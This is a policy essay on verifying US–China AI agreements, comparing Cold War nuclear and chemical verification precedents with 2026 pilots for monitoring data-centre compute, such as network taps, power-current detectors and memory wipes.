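Bucknall and colleagues don't trace what Soviet engineers did with the designs, so the case is better evidence that a government will disclose safety technology to a rival than that disclosure speeds up its use. The locks were also easier to share than verification equipment would be. The Soviet Union could fit them to its own weapons without giving Americans access to those weapons, and the United States would benefit even if it could never check. But a network tap in Shenzhen is of little use to the British government unless British inspectors can confirm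 that it works.

### Which AI research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical AI safety research rivals could work on together, and compare the risks in four areas. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere or help one side's rival. It might also expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. The table summarizes their assessments.

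| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if checks cover only facts all parties know | Possible, through details of hardware and sites | Hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal on familiar topics | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little directly, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
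| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since it has many uses | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Model evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, through ways of drawing out a model's full abilities | High for subjects such as hacking | Small for shared tests, larger with access to models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. Verification is easier mainly because it confirms a claim somebody has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. There are exceptions, such as mathematical methods for proving that a model meets a specification, which might reveal properties its developers did not know about.

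Verification carries a greater risk of exposing secrets. Developing a mechanism inside a chip may take detailed knowledge of that chip, and inspectors counting processors may also see a data centre's security systems. Bucknall and colleagues note that some designs avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the type of chip, which is another argument for taps. Their comparison covers only risks, so a government can't use it to judge whether joint verification research would be worth the money.

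Publishing research also differs from doing it jointly. Partners in a joint project can limit who sees the results, while a published paper is available to every government and can't be withdrawn. A rival that only reads the paper has had no chance to plant a backdoor in the design, but it may suspect that the publisher has planted one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing the whole system as open-source software, with large rewards for people who find flaws. This would also help reduce the rival's suspicion, provided the rival can confirm that the installed equipment runs the published code.

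Chinese researchers show some signs of interest. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. At unofficial talks in Venice, Western and Chinese academics also identified verification as a possible area for cooperation.

In August 2026, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University called for tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of what AI systems do, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, and that AI safety need not wait for trust either. The article shows that these ideas are familiar at a leading Chinese university,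 but it is an opinion piece that reports no experiments, so it is weak evidence that anyone in China is building or testing published designs. A verification paper that American and Chinese researchers published together in November 2026 is stronger evidence of interest.

Dong also writes that, from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests, so American publications may not be enough. Open designs and data would address part of this objection, but Dong wants rivals to design the checks jointly.

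### How publication can backfire

The test ban talks also show what can happen when one side publishes a way to cheat. In early 1959 Latter presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The panel advising Eisenhower thought a cheat could probably make an explosion look only about ten times smaller, so that a 20-kiloton test would resemble a 2-kiloton one. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money finding ways around it.

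Late that year Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe formally presented the theory in Geneva. Bethe later said that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. An article by the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute calls the possibility of such cheating a long-standing obstacle to verification.

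The American effort to test the theory suggests that the method would not have been easy for a violator to use. In 1962 engineers planned a cavity for a small test explosion, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, and a violator would also have had to keep the digging secret. Opponents of the treaty could use the theory as an argument years before anyone knew how practical the method was. Researchers who publish a way around a network tap could limit this kind of damage by also reporting how much it would cost to use and what might detect it.

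Publishing realistic test results from one's own working data centre might also reveal its layout, its security systems and how much computing it does for the military. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by testing on a separate cluster that does no secret work, though such a cluster may be easier to monitor than a real site.

Governments also worry that announcing a discovery reveals what their intelligence services can detect. On 2 February 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the Soviet Union had apparently tested a nuclear weapon underground that day. The speed of the detection pleased supporters of a test ban, but Moscow also learned something about American monitoring from it. Few if any of those supporters knew that six of the new network's stations had already picked up a smaller Soviet test in October 1961. That information would have helped their case, but the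 earlier test did not appear widely in lists of Soviet explosions until the 1980s.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is now a rule in cryptography, and designers who follow it can publish the whole method. If a key leaks, they only have to change the key.

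A spot check depends on the prover not knowing in advance which records the verifier will choose. The prover can know the method, and even that the verifier will re-run 60 records, without lowering the 95 per cent chance of detection in the earlier example. If the prover learns beforehand which 60, the chance falls to zero. The gateway and the zero-knowledge warhead test also depend on unpredictable choices, so their designers lose little by publishing the methods.

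The rule is less helpful for sensors, because their limits are physical and nobody can change them quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten have published an estimate that satellites may miss data centres below 10 megawatts, and a violator could respond by building several smaller ones. A capable government would probably have made a similar estimate, so publishing it may have done little harm. A more exact figure for a particular intelligence satellite would be more useful to a violator.

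Flaws in a design are harder to decide about, because publication helps both the people who might fix them and the people who might exploit them. Let *q* be the chance that a violator would find a flaw without help. Let *f* be the chance that designers fix it in time if it is public, and *g* the chance that they do so if it stays private. Publication lowers the chance that the violator can use the flaw if

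1 − *f* < *q*(1 − *g*)

With invented values of 0.6 for *q*, 0.7 for *f* and 0.2 for *g*, the violator has a usable flaw 30 per cent of the time after publication and 48 per cent of the time with secrecy. If nobody can fix the flaw, secrecy is better, because the figures become 100 per cent after publication and 60 per cent with secrecy. If the violator is a state with excellent engineers, *q* is close to one, so publication is better whenever it makes a fix noticeably more likely.

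| Material | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, code and parts lists | Everyone | Rivals can study and copy the equipment before talks begin |
| Test results, with raw data and error margins | Everyone | Others can check the error rates on their own hardware |
| Flaws that designers can fix | Designers first, then everyone | Others can confirm that the fix works |
| Flaws with no known fix | Designers and the governments that might rely on the tool | A violator would gain more than the defenders |
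| Secret keys and upcoming random choices | Only the party that holds them | The checks fail if they leak |
| Layout and security of real sites | Inspectors, as far as the agreement requires | Attackers could use them |
| Limits of sensors used under the agreement | All parties to the agreement | The prover has to know what the sensors reveal |
| Limits of national intelligence | The government that owns it | A violator could plan around them |

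The two kinds of sensor limit need different treatment because a prover won't certify a device without knowing how much it can detect. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and the observed country could inspect the plane before takeoff. Anyone planning to hide something therefore knew what the cameras could record. Spy satellites operated outside the treaty, so their owners could keep the limits secret.

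## Demonstrations before a treaty

A rival can learn from a published design how equipment should work, but neither side knows how it performs at a foreign site until someone tries it there. Such a trial can take place before there is a treaty. In July 1986, American seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, began recording about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site, although no agreement between the American and Soviet governments provided for it.

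### Three seismic stations in Kazakhstan

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect the limit. By the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of probable violations, and it opposed a complete ban on testing. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had suspended Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban.

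According to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987), Cochran, an NRDC scientist, presented the idea at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, got his government's approval within six days, and the two organisations signed an agreement on 28 May. Under the agreement, they would set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site and staff them jointly.

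The agreement gave the NRDC a month to get started. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in little more than a week. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. The team opened a station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, and had three stations running by the end of August. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimates the first year's cost at $2.4 million, a small fraction of what Project Vela had spent each year on underground tests.

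The first instruments stood on the surface. For the permanent ones, Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there is less noise from wind and traffic. The stations recorded this background noise, along with earthquakes, industrial explosions and American nuclear tests in Nevada.

The seismologists particularly wanted to know how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region, because of an old worry that a country could cheat by muffling a bomb in a large cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that a cavity can make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies but probably only 7 to 10 times weaker at high ones. Charles Archambeau, who led the project's seismic research, had argued with two colleagues that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of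 them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a very low limit on tests even if a country used a cavity to hide them. They had assumed that the sites would be quiet and that the rock would carry the waves well, and the first recordings were consistent with both assumptions.

The stations could also help settle the accusations about the 150-kiloton limit. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, so a bomb in Kazakhstan looks bigger on distant seismometers than the same bomb in Nevada. A wave from Nevada to Kazakhstan crosses the same rock as a wave going the other way and loses the same share of its strength. The US government knew how powerful its own tests were, so it could use the Kazakh recordings of them to work out the loss, and then correct its estimates of Soviet tests recorded in Nevada.

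Cochran reported that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion a year later from much broader evidence. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests above it. Random error should produce this pattern, because if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be too high.

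In September 1987, fourteen American scientists went to the Semipalatinsk area and, with their Soviet colleagues, set off three large chemical explosions to test how sensitive the project's seismic stations were. *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (Cochran, 1989) describes the experiment. One recording from the project clearly shows a chemical blast of 0.01 kilotons, about ten tonnes of TNT, from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. Seismologists still disagreed about how far such results would hold elsewhere, because three stations around one test site could not represent the whole Soviet Union.

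### What each government could still block

American donors paid for the NRDC's share, but the project needed Soviet consent to start, and the Soviet government kept control of the sites. It resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military official flew in a few days before, had the instruments switched off and sealed, and came back the day after. The seismologists then had trouble getting to the stations to restart them. Over the next two months the stations were off about half the time.

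Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the project was meant to show that instruments could detect secret tests, and these tests were not secret. The shutdowns even gave the NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which outsiders had never had before. But a treaty could hardly allow the same arrangement, because a host that can turn off the instruments for several days could set off a second, undeclared bomb in that time.

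The American side of the project met a different obstacle. When the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists in September 1986 to help choose sites in Nevada, the US government delayed their visas, then ruled that they could see the sites only if they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring explosions. They declined, so the government limited their stay to seven days. The two teams worked in La Jolla, California, several hundred kilometres from the sites, and chose them from slides, rock samples and maps.

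The NRDC had offered to hand the project over to the US government, which eventually took up much of the work. In April 1988 an American research consortium and the US Geological Survey began a joint seismic programme with the Soviet Academy, using federal money. Cochran (1990) reports in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that four of the five stations planned under a second NRDC agreement were operating by September 1988. They were in new locations, spread more widely across the Soviet Union.

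### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX measures the power of an explosion from very close by. Engineers drill a second hole next to the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. Electronics at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. Engineers can then calculate the explosion's power from this speed and the properties of the rock. Specialists call this a hydrodynamic method because rock under such pressure behaves like a fluid.

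The US government wanted to use CORRTEX on every large Soviet test. Soviet experts thought it worked well for measuring one's own bombs but poorly for checking another country's. They said the result could be wrong by a factor of two or more if the host gave misleading information about the rock or the position of the cable. They preferred seismology, which did not require foreigners at the test site for every explosion.

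In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on the same explosions. The United States set off a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set off one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side sent scientists to the other's test site to make hydrodynamic measurements, and both recorded the explosions with seismometers. Each side also gave the other the yields of five of its own earlier tests.

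In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used two kinds of seismic wave to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion. They relied on calibration curves that seismologists had already worked out, so the method could not have been adjusted to fit the answer. The US government kept the official results classified. In July 1990 Cochran complained that this secrecy was hampering independent research, and said the Soviets did not object to releasing the results.

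Specialists express the error in such estimates as a factor. With a factor of two, the true yield will be between half and double the estimate 95% of the time. Combining *n* independent methods that each have a factor of *U* reduces the overall factor to *U*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>, so three methods that each have a factor of two have a combined factor of about 1.5.

| Method | Factor | Range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
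|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as the US government used it in the mid-1980s | 2 | 75–300 |
| Seismic, with newer methods combined | 1.5 | 100–225 |
| CORRTEX, for explosions above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Seismic, with stations inside the Soviet Union and known yields, 1990 | About 1.15 | 130–173 |

The last row comes from Cochran's estimate of about 15 per cent, which the experiment helped make possible. Seismologists can calibrate a test site if they know the true yields of some explosions there. By 1990 they knew the yields of at least ten at Semipalatinsk: the joint explosion, five that the Soviets had disclosed to the Americans, and four that Soviet scientists had published. The United States had wanted the experiment partly to promote CORRTEX, but it also made seismology, the competing method, more accurate. Cochran wrote that installing the new seismic network and running it for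 a year cost a fraction of a single hydrodynamic measurement in the Soviet Union.

The experiment made a compromise easier. In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules for verifying the treaty. The rules allowed both methods and gave them equal weight, and the governments ratified the treaty later that year, after a long delay. The rules named three seismic stations in the Soviet Union that the United States could use. Two of them, Arti and Obninsk, were among the stations planned under the NRDC's second agreement.

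Cochran nevertheless thought the argument about accuracy unnecessary. In 1974, American officials had considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough, partly because weapons designers don't need to test a warhead at full power. Cochran saw the insistence on CORRTEX as a tactic to head off a complete test ban, since CORRTEX can't detect a secret explosion. He quoted Frank Gaffney, a former official in Reagan's Defense Department, who wrote in 1988 that the more time is spent on such techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off" demands for a complete ban. A demonstration can therefore delay an agreement if one side keeps asking for more tests of a tool that is already good enough.

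### Trial inspections without a partner

Governments can rehearse some kinds of verification at home. In the late 1980s, negotiators in Geneva were working on a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The treaty would need inspections of ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. From 1988, about twenty countries held national trial inspections. Each country had its own officials act as foreign inspectors at one of its plants under the draft rules, and the governments reported to the Geneva conference on what had gone wrong.

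Britain also practised challenge inspections, the most sensitive kind of visit, in which one country demands to see a site where it suspects a violation. The United States had proposed in 1984 that inspectors be allowed to go almost anywhere at short notice, but its military and intelligence agencies became uneasy about admitting foreigners to secret sites. British officials practised at military sites and found they could usually answer an inspector's question without showing everything in the room.

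This approach, known as managed access, became part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. The host may remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. But a host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

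The trials were better at showing how much an inspection revealed than whether it would catch a cheat. A British official who played the inspector at a British base had no hidden weapons to find, and the base's staff had no reason to deceive him. No member has demanded a challenge inspection, so managed access is still untested against someone determined to cheat.

An AI trial could follow the same pattern. A government could install network taps in a domestic data centre, such as the verifiable one proposed for the United States, and have its own specialists act as the foreign inspectors. The specialists would then report which of the operator's secrets they had learned, and the operator could ask for changes before any foreigner saw the site.

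### AI pilots in late 2026

The AI pilots are much smaller than these exercises, and none involves two rival governments. The recomputation rack Amodo is building and the testbed Lucid Computing is planning are attempts at complete systems. Two other projects test single components. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tries to recognise hidden training from a chip's electricity use. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove that a computer has erased its memory.

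| Pilot | Hardware | Claim tested | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A rack of H200s with network taps | The recorded outputs came from the declared model | Under construction | Amodo |
| Adversarial testbed | Two servers with 16 H100s in total | Where the chips are, what they do and which model they run | Attack tests still to come | A government-funded institute that hosts the servers |
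| Supply current | One H200 | The chip did only declared work | Detected all 188 hidden training episodes | Kimpson, on a chip hosted by Amodo |
| Memory wipe | A Raspberry Pi and H200 hardware | Nothing stored before the wipe survived it | About 43 minutes for a larger machine without disks, 24 hours with them | Amodo Design |

**Recomputation.** Amodo's rack will re-run samples of the tapped traffic using DiFR, a method that is supposed to distinguish harmless rounding differences from those caused by a different model. Roy Rinberg, a Harvard researcher, has also built a prototype that addresses this problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers.

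**Adversarial testbed.** In Lucid's servers, a small circuit board will start before everything else, check the firmware and sign the power readings. The chips will provide evidence of which model they have loaded, and a programmable network card will limit and record traffic. A separate computer will compare all this with a signed description of the job. The institute's attackers will try to fake each signal, send data out by hidden routes and tamper with the equipment.

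Lucid's targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and estimating their computing work from power readings to within 10 per cent. That margin is harmless with 16 chips, but in a data centre with 100,000 it would equal the output of 10,000 chips. Lucid acknowledges that scaling up is unsolved and that the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

**Supply current.** Kimpson clamped a sensor around a cable supplying power to an H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector trained only on permitted work (here, answering users' questions and idling) flagged anything else. On the test day, the chip alternated between permitted work and 192 short bursts of training. The recordings of four bursts were cut off. The detector caught the other 188, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

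This is stronger evidence than earlier studies on clusters where nobody was trying to hide anything. Researchers have usually taught software to recognise training from examples, but Kimpson's detector didn't need any examples of cheating. Kimpson reports that two other studies from 2026 reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy using examples, but that detection fell below 50 per cent against some disguises the software had not seen. In one of these studies, a second test restored detection to at least 98 per cent.

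But the experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. If 100,000 chips with such detectors each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would also face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but a real system would need a way to combine readings.

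The detector's main weakness is the recording of permitted work that it uses for comparison. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5 per cent of the recording's 340 five-second readings would have triggered an alarm. If an operator secretly ran training during 18 more readings, or 90 seconds, training would make up about 5 per cent of the recording. The alarm level would then rise so far that the detector would miss one kind of hidden training completely. A check with undisguised training would not expose the problem, because the detector would still flag more than 99 per cent of it.

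Memory wipes could prevent an operator from training a forbidden model a little at a time and keeping the partial results in the cluster. The verifier would regularly have the operator fill the memory with data the verifier can predict, leaving no room for anything else, and then ask for random pieces of it to check that the memory is full.

The operator could cheat by storing something else and recalculating each missing piece of data on request, so the verifier requires an answer within a thousandth of a second. The main processor in Amodo's test can do about 40,900 hash calculations in that time, and Amodo arranges the data so that recalculating a piece takes at least 65,536. This works only if the verifier knows what hardware is in the building, because an operator with a hidden processor twice as fast could answer in time.

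The experiments also revealed a practical problem that would have been hard to predict on paper. Amodo's disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but its speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and averaged about 160 megabytes a second over the whole disk, so wiping a large machine with disks could take 24 hours. If inspectors required a wipe every week, a 24-hour wipe would use about 14 per cent of the machine's working time, while a 43-minute wipe would use less than half a per cent. Amodo is now considering data centres that keep disks apart from the AI chips.

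### What a test at home can prove

These pilots can show whether the equipment works on real hardware and roughly what it will cost. They can also measure how much secret information leaks, at least to known methods of spying, because the domestic operator knows all the secrets and can check whether any appear in the equipment's output.

Demonstrations can't show what happens when a state controls the building and wants to cheat. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the sensor and doesn't adjust its disguises to the detector. A state could try to do both, perhaps by adding a second power supply that bypasses the sensor. FAR.AI expects that reports from chips inside an adversary's data centre will not be enough on their own, and suggests adding measurements from outside. Hired attackers don't have a state's secret techniques, and a state is unlikely to reveal them in a public test.

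The Soviet shutdowns show another limit of demonstrations. The seismometers worked, and most of the project's difficulties came from the two governments' restrictions on when the instruments could run, who could travel, and how soon the staff could return. A test in Sheffield can't show how often Chinese officials would ask inspectors to switch off a tap for national security reasons, or how soon they would let the inspectors back in.

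The two sides could answer such questions in the first stage of an agreement. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a ban on nuclear tests above 10 kilotons, a limit that stations outside the Soviet Union could already monitor. The parties would install a network designed for one or two kilotons and lower the limit as they gained experience. Similarly, the first stage of an AI agreement could rely on inspectors and shutdowns while the parties tested taps that might later allow more work.

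### How much time the demonstrations saved

Nobody can rerun the 1980s without these demonstrations, so the estimates in the table are rough judgements based on the order of events.

| Demonstration | What followed | What else was changing | Plausible time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC stations, 1986 | A government seismic programme in April 1988 | Gorbachev had already offered verification | One to two years for stations inside the Soviet Union, none visible for a complete ban |
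| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | New treaty rules in June 1990 | On-site inspections had begun under the 1987 missile treaty | Several months to a year, if the US government would have insisted on CORRTEX anyway |
| Trial chemical inspections, from 1988 | Managed access in the 1993 convention | The Cold War ended, and the US gave up plans to keep some chemical weapons | Several months to a year |

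The NRDC's first station opened 21 months before the government programme began. The programme inherited working relations with Soviet seismologists and plans for new stations, which officials starting from nothing would probably have needed a year or more to arrange. The NRDC project may also have made some politicians more willing to support a ban. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC credits the project with persuading some moderate members, though it had a motive to see its own influence in the vote. The House dropped the measure in talks with the Senate shortly before a US–Soviet summit. The stations can't have caused Gorbachev's change of policy, because that change made them possible.

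Any estimate of how much the Joint Verification Experiment sped up the treaty depends on what would have happened without it. Teams from both countries had drilled the holes, installed the cables and handled each other's equipment, so the negotiators could write rules for work that people had already done, which plausibly saved months of argument. But if the Reagan administration had accepted seismic monitoring in 1986, which Cochran thought the evidence already justified, the treaty could have come into force years earlier without any experiment.

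The trial inspections carried the least risk of delay, because governments held them during the talks. They gave negotiators a tested compromise on challenge inspections, one of the last big disputes. Meanwhile, the 1991 war with Iraq made a ban seem more urgent. In May of that year, President Bush renounced any use of chemical weapons once the treaty took effect, even in retaliation, and dropped the American demand to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make such weapons had joined. Without these bigger changes, the treaty might have come much later, even with a well-rehearsed inspection procedure.

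## Joint development and joint testing

When American engineers took CORRTEX to Semipalatinsk in 1988, they had finished developing it, and Soviet experts already distrusted it. Rivals can also start working together earlier, while they are still deciding what a tool should measure. An actor working alone finishes sooner because nobody else has to agree on the design, but a rival that helped design the tool has less left to check when it is installed.

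The American verification consortium proposed after "Pacing the Frontier" faces a choice between setting up quickly and involving other governments. The Institute for Progress admits in a footnote that US government involvement might reduce foreign governments' confidence in the technology. It would prefer that other governments take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but thinks the urgency probably makes "setup speed more important than international buy-in".

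The rest of the institute's plan could lower Chinese confidence further. Its 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chip exports and more spying on Chinese AI companies, which would give Chinese engineers good reason to search any equipment from the programme for hidden functions. Three nuclear arms control projects show what rivals or allies gained by working together from the start, and how long it took.

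### The Group of Scientific Experts

From 1958 to 1973, government seismologists met occasionally in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a test ban. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after the last of these meetings two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify an international monitoring system. The group had to work out which seismic stations to use, how the stations would send their data, and what the data centres would do with it.

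Few governments wanted a complete test ban at the time. The group's research had no connection to political negotiations, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification. Experts from 27 countries took part in the group's early work. Console's list shows no Soviet expert at the first session in August 1976, but Soviet experts joined within a year.

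The experts first agreed on what the stations should report. Every day, analysts at each station would measure when each seismic wave arrived, how large it was and how fast it oscillated. A typical station would detect ten or more events a day. The measurements were short enough to send by telex over the network that weather services used. Full recordings took up far more space, so a station would send them only when somebody asked about a suspicious event. Agreeing on this beforehand reduced the risk of another dispute like the one in 1959 over American seismometers.

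The group then tested the system in three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Trial | What the countries exchanged | Who analysed the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Summaries, mainly over the weather network | Experimental data centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Data in real time, eventually from over 200 stations and other facilities | A prototype centre in Arlington with international staff |

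The third trial began about a year into the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators were to take the group's work into account. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators relied heavily on the experts and their work, and that the three trials became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. They were Norwegian participants in the effort and may overrate its influence, but the mandate supports their account.

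The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, after less than three years of talks. The group had needed eight years to reach its first trial and another seven to reach its second. Negotiators starting without this work in 1994 could have moved much faster, with better computers and a real deadline, but they would probably still have needed several years to agree on a worldwide system and test it. The group probably saved about that much time in the acceptance period, since seismologists could already detect nuclear tests well enough by the late 1960s.

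The treaty has not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring system already works. Ringdal and colleagues report that the treaty's preparatory organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities by late 2021, and that the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

The group was slow, partly because it had no treaty to prepare for until the 1990s. Its 1978 design included full recordings, but participants did not exchange them in a large trial until 1991. Console attributes much of the early delay to limited technology. Reaching agreement among so many countries probably took time as well. The group adopted its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984) unanimously, and if it needed unanimity, any member could have delayed the report.

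### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began working together on how to verify that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead. Only Britain had warheads, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so British engineers could not share warhead designs with the Norwegians. The project therefore had a real secret to protect, even though the two countries were allies and neither expected the other to cheat.

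In June 2009 the partners rehearsed an inspection in Norway with their roles reversed. The Norwegians played a country dismantling a warhead, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. The British gained experience of asking for access that a host did not want to give, and the Norwegians gained experience of protecting a secret.

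The two countries also built an information barrier together, so engineers from both sides knew why each part was there and didn't have to work out the other side's design from a finished device. Inspectors would still have had to authenticate the device at every visit.

Britain and Norway reported their results to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2010 and 2015. The project produced prototypes and experienced people, but no treaty has yet called for the information barrier. The project is also only weak evidence about how joint development would work between rivals, because Norwegian engineers had little reason to fear that British intelligence had sabotaged the parts, whereas Chinese engineers working with Americans would have to consider that possibility.

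### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996, the United States and Russia started a harder project with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Both countries had more plutonium and enriched uranium from the Cold War than they needed. They planned for the IAEA to confirm that material removed from their weapons programmes never returned to them, even while some of it was still in the form of classified weapon parts.

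The partners developed a method for checking a few properties behind an information barrier, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether the amount exceeded a minimum. They also drafted a model legal agreement to govern the inspections. The project ended in 2002 after six years, and neither government concluded an agreement to use the methods.

In the waiting-time model, this is a case where research and part of the acceptance work went ahead but the two governments never became willing. They were friendly enough to develop the methods together, but they never committed to submitting their material for inspection. Joint research is a much weaker sign of willingness than it may appear, because a government can join a project without giving up much and leave the hard decision for later.

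### What the partners could not have done alone

A country that writes a specification alone can't know which parts a rival will reject. The seismologists found out by negotiating the specification years before diplomats needed it. In an AI project, American and Chinese engineers could settle in advance how often a tap should report, how large a mismatch counts as a failure, and who may examine a device that breaks. If one side writes these rules by itself, the other may dispute all of them when the equipment arrives.

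Joint work also produced experts on both sides who had used the same system. Scientists from many countries helped develop and run the prototype centre in Arlington, and several of its analysts and engineers later worked on the permanent system in Vienna. This mattered because, as Ringdal and colleagues explain, the test-ban treaty organisation supplies data, but each member government has to judge for itself whether a suspicious event was a violation. Governments without their own experts would have to rely on somebody else's judgement.

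People from many countries had worked with the software by the time the treaty needed it. The prototype centre used it to list 99,212 seismic events and transferred it to the centre in Vienna in stages, finishing in early 2002. In the 1991 trial, analysts in Moscow and Arlington worked on the shared data. If one centre had reported an explosion and the other an earthquake, both could have checked the same recordings to find out why. Two governments with copies of the same readings from a data centre could compare their conclusions in the same way.

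Seismology was an easy subject for this kind of cooperation because earthquake waves are not secret. VERTIC points out that verifying disarmament would involve many more kinds of objects and sites, some of them highly sensitive. Verifying AI data centres presents the same difficulty, so the two warhead projects are closer precedents than the successful seismic one.

### American and Chinese work on AI

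American and Chinese researchers talk regularly but share no equipment, which is roughly the stage the seismologists had reached in the early 1970s. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on AI in the two countries, reports that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side also published three reports of its own on AI terminology. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, a US-based nonprofit, met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

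On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western co-authors. It starts from past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that somebody can check. For example, "our models are safe" is too vague to verify, but "this cluster ran only models that passed test X" is specific enough.

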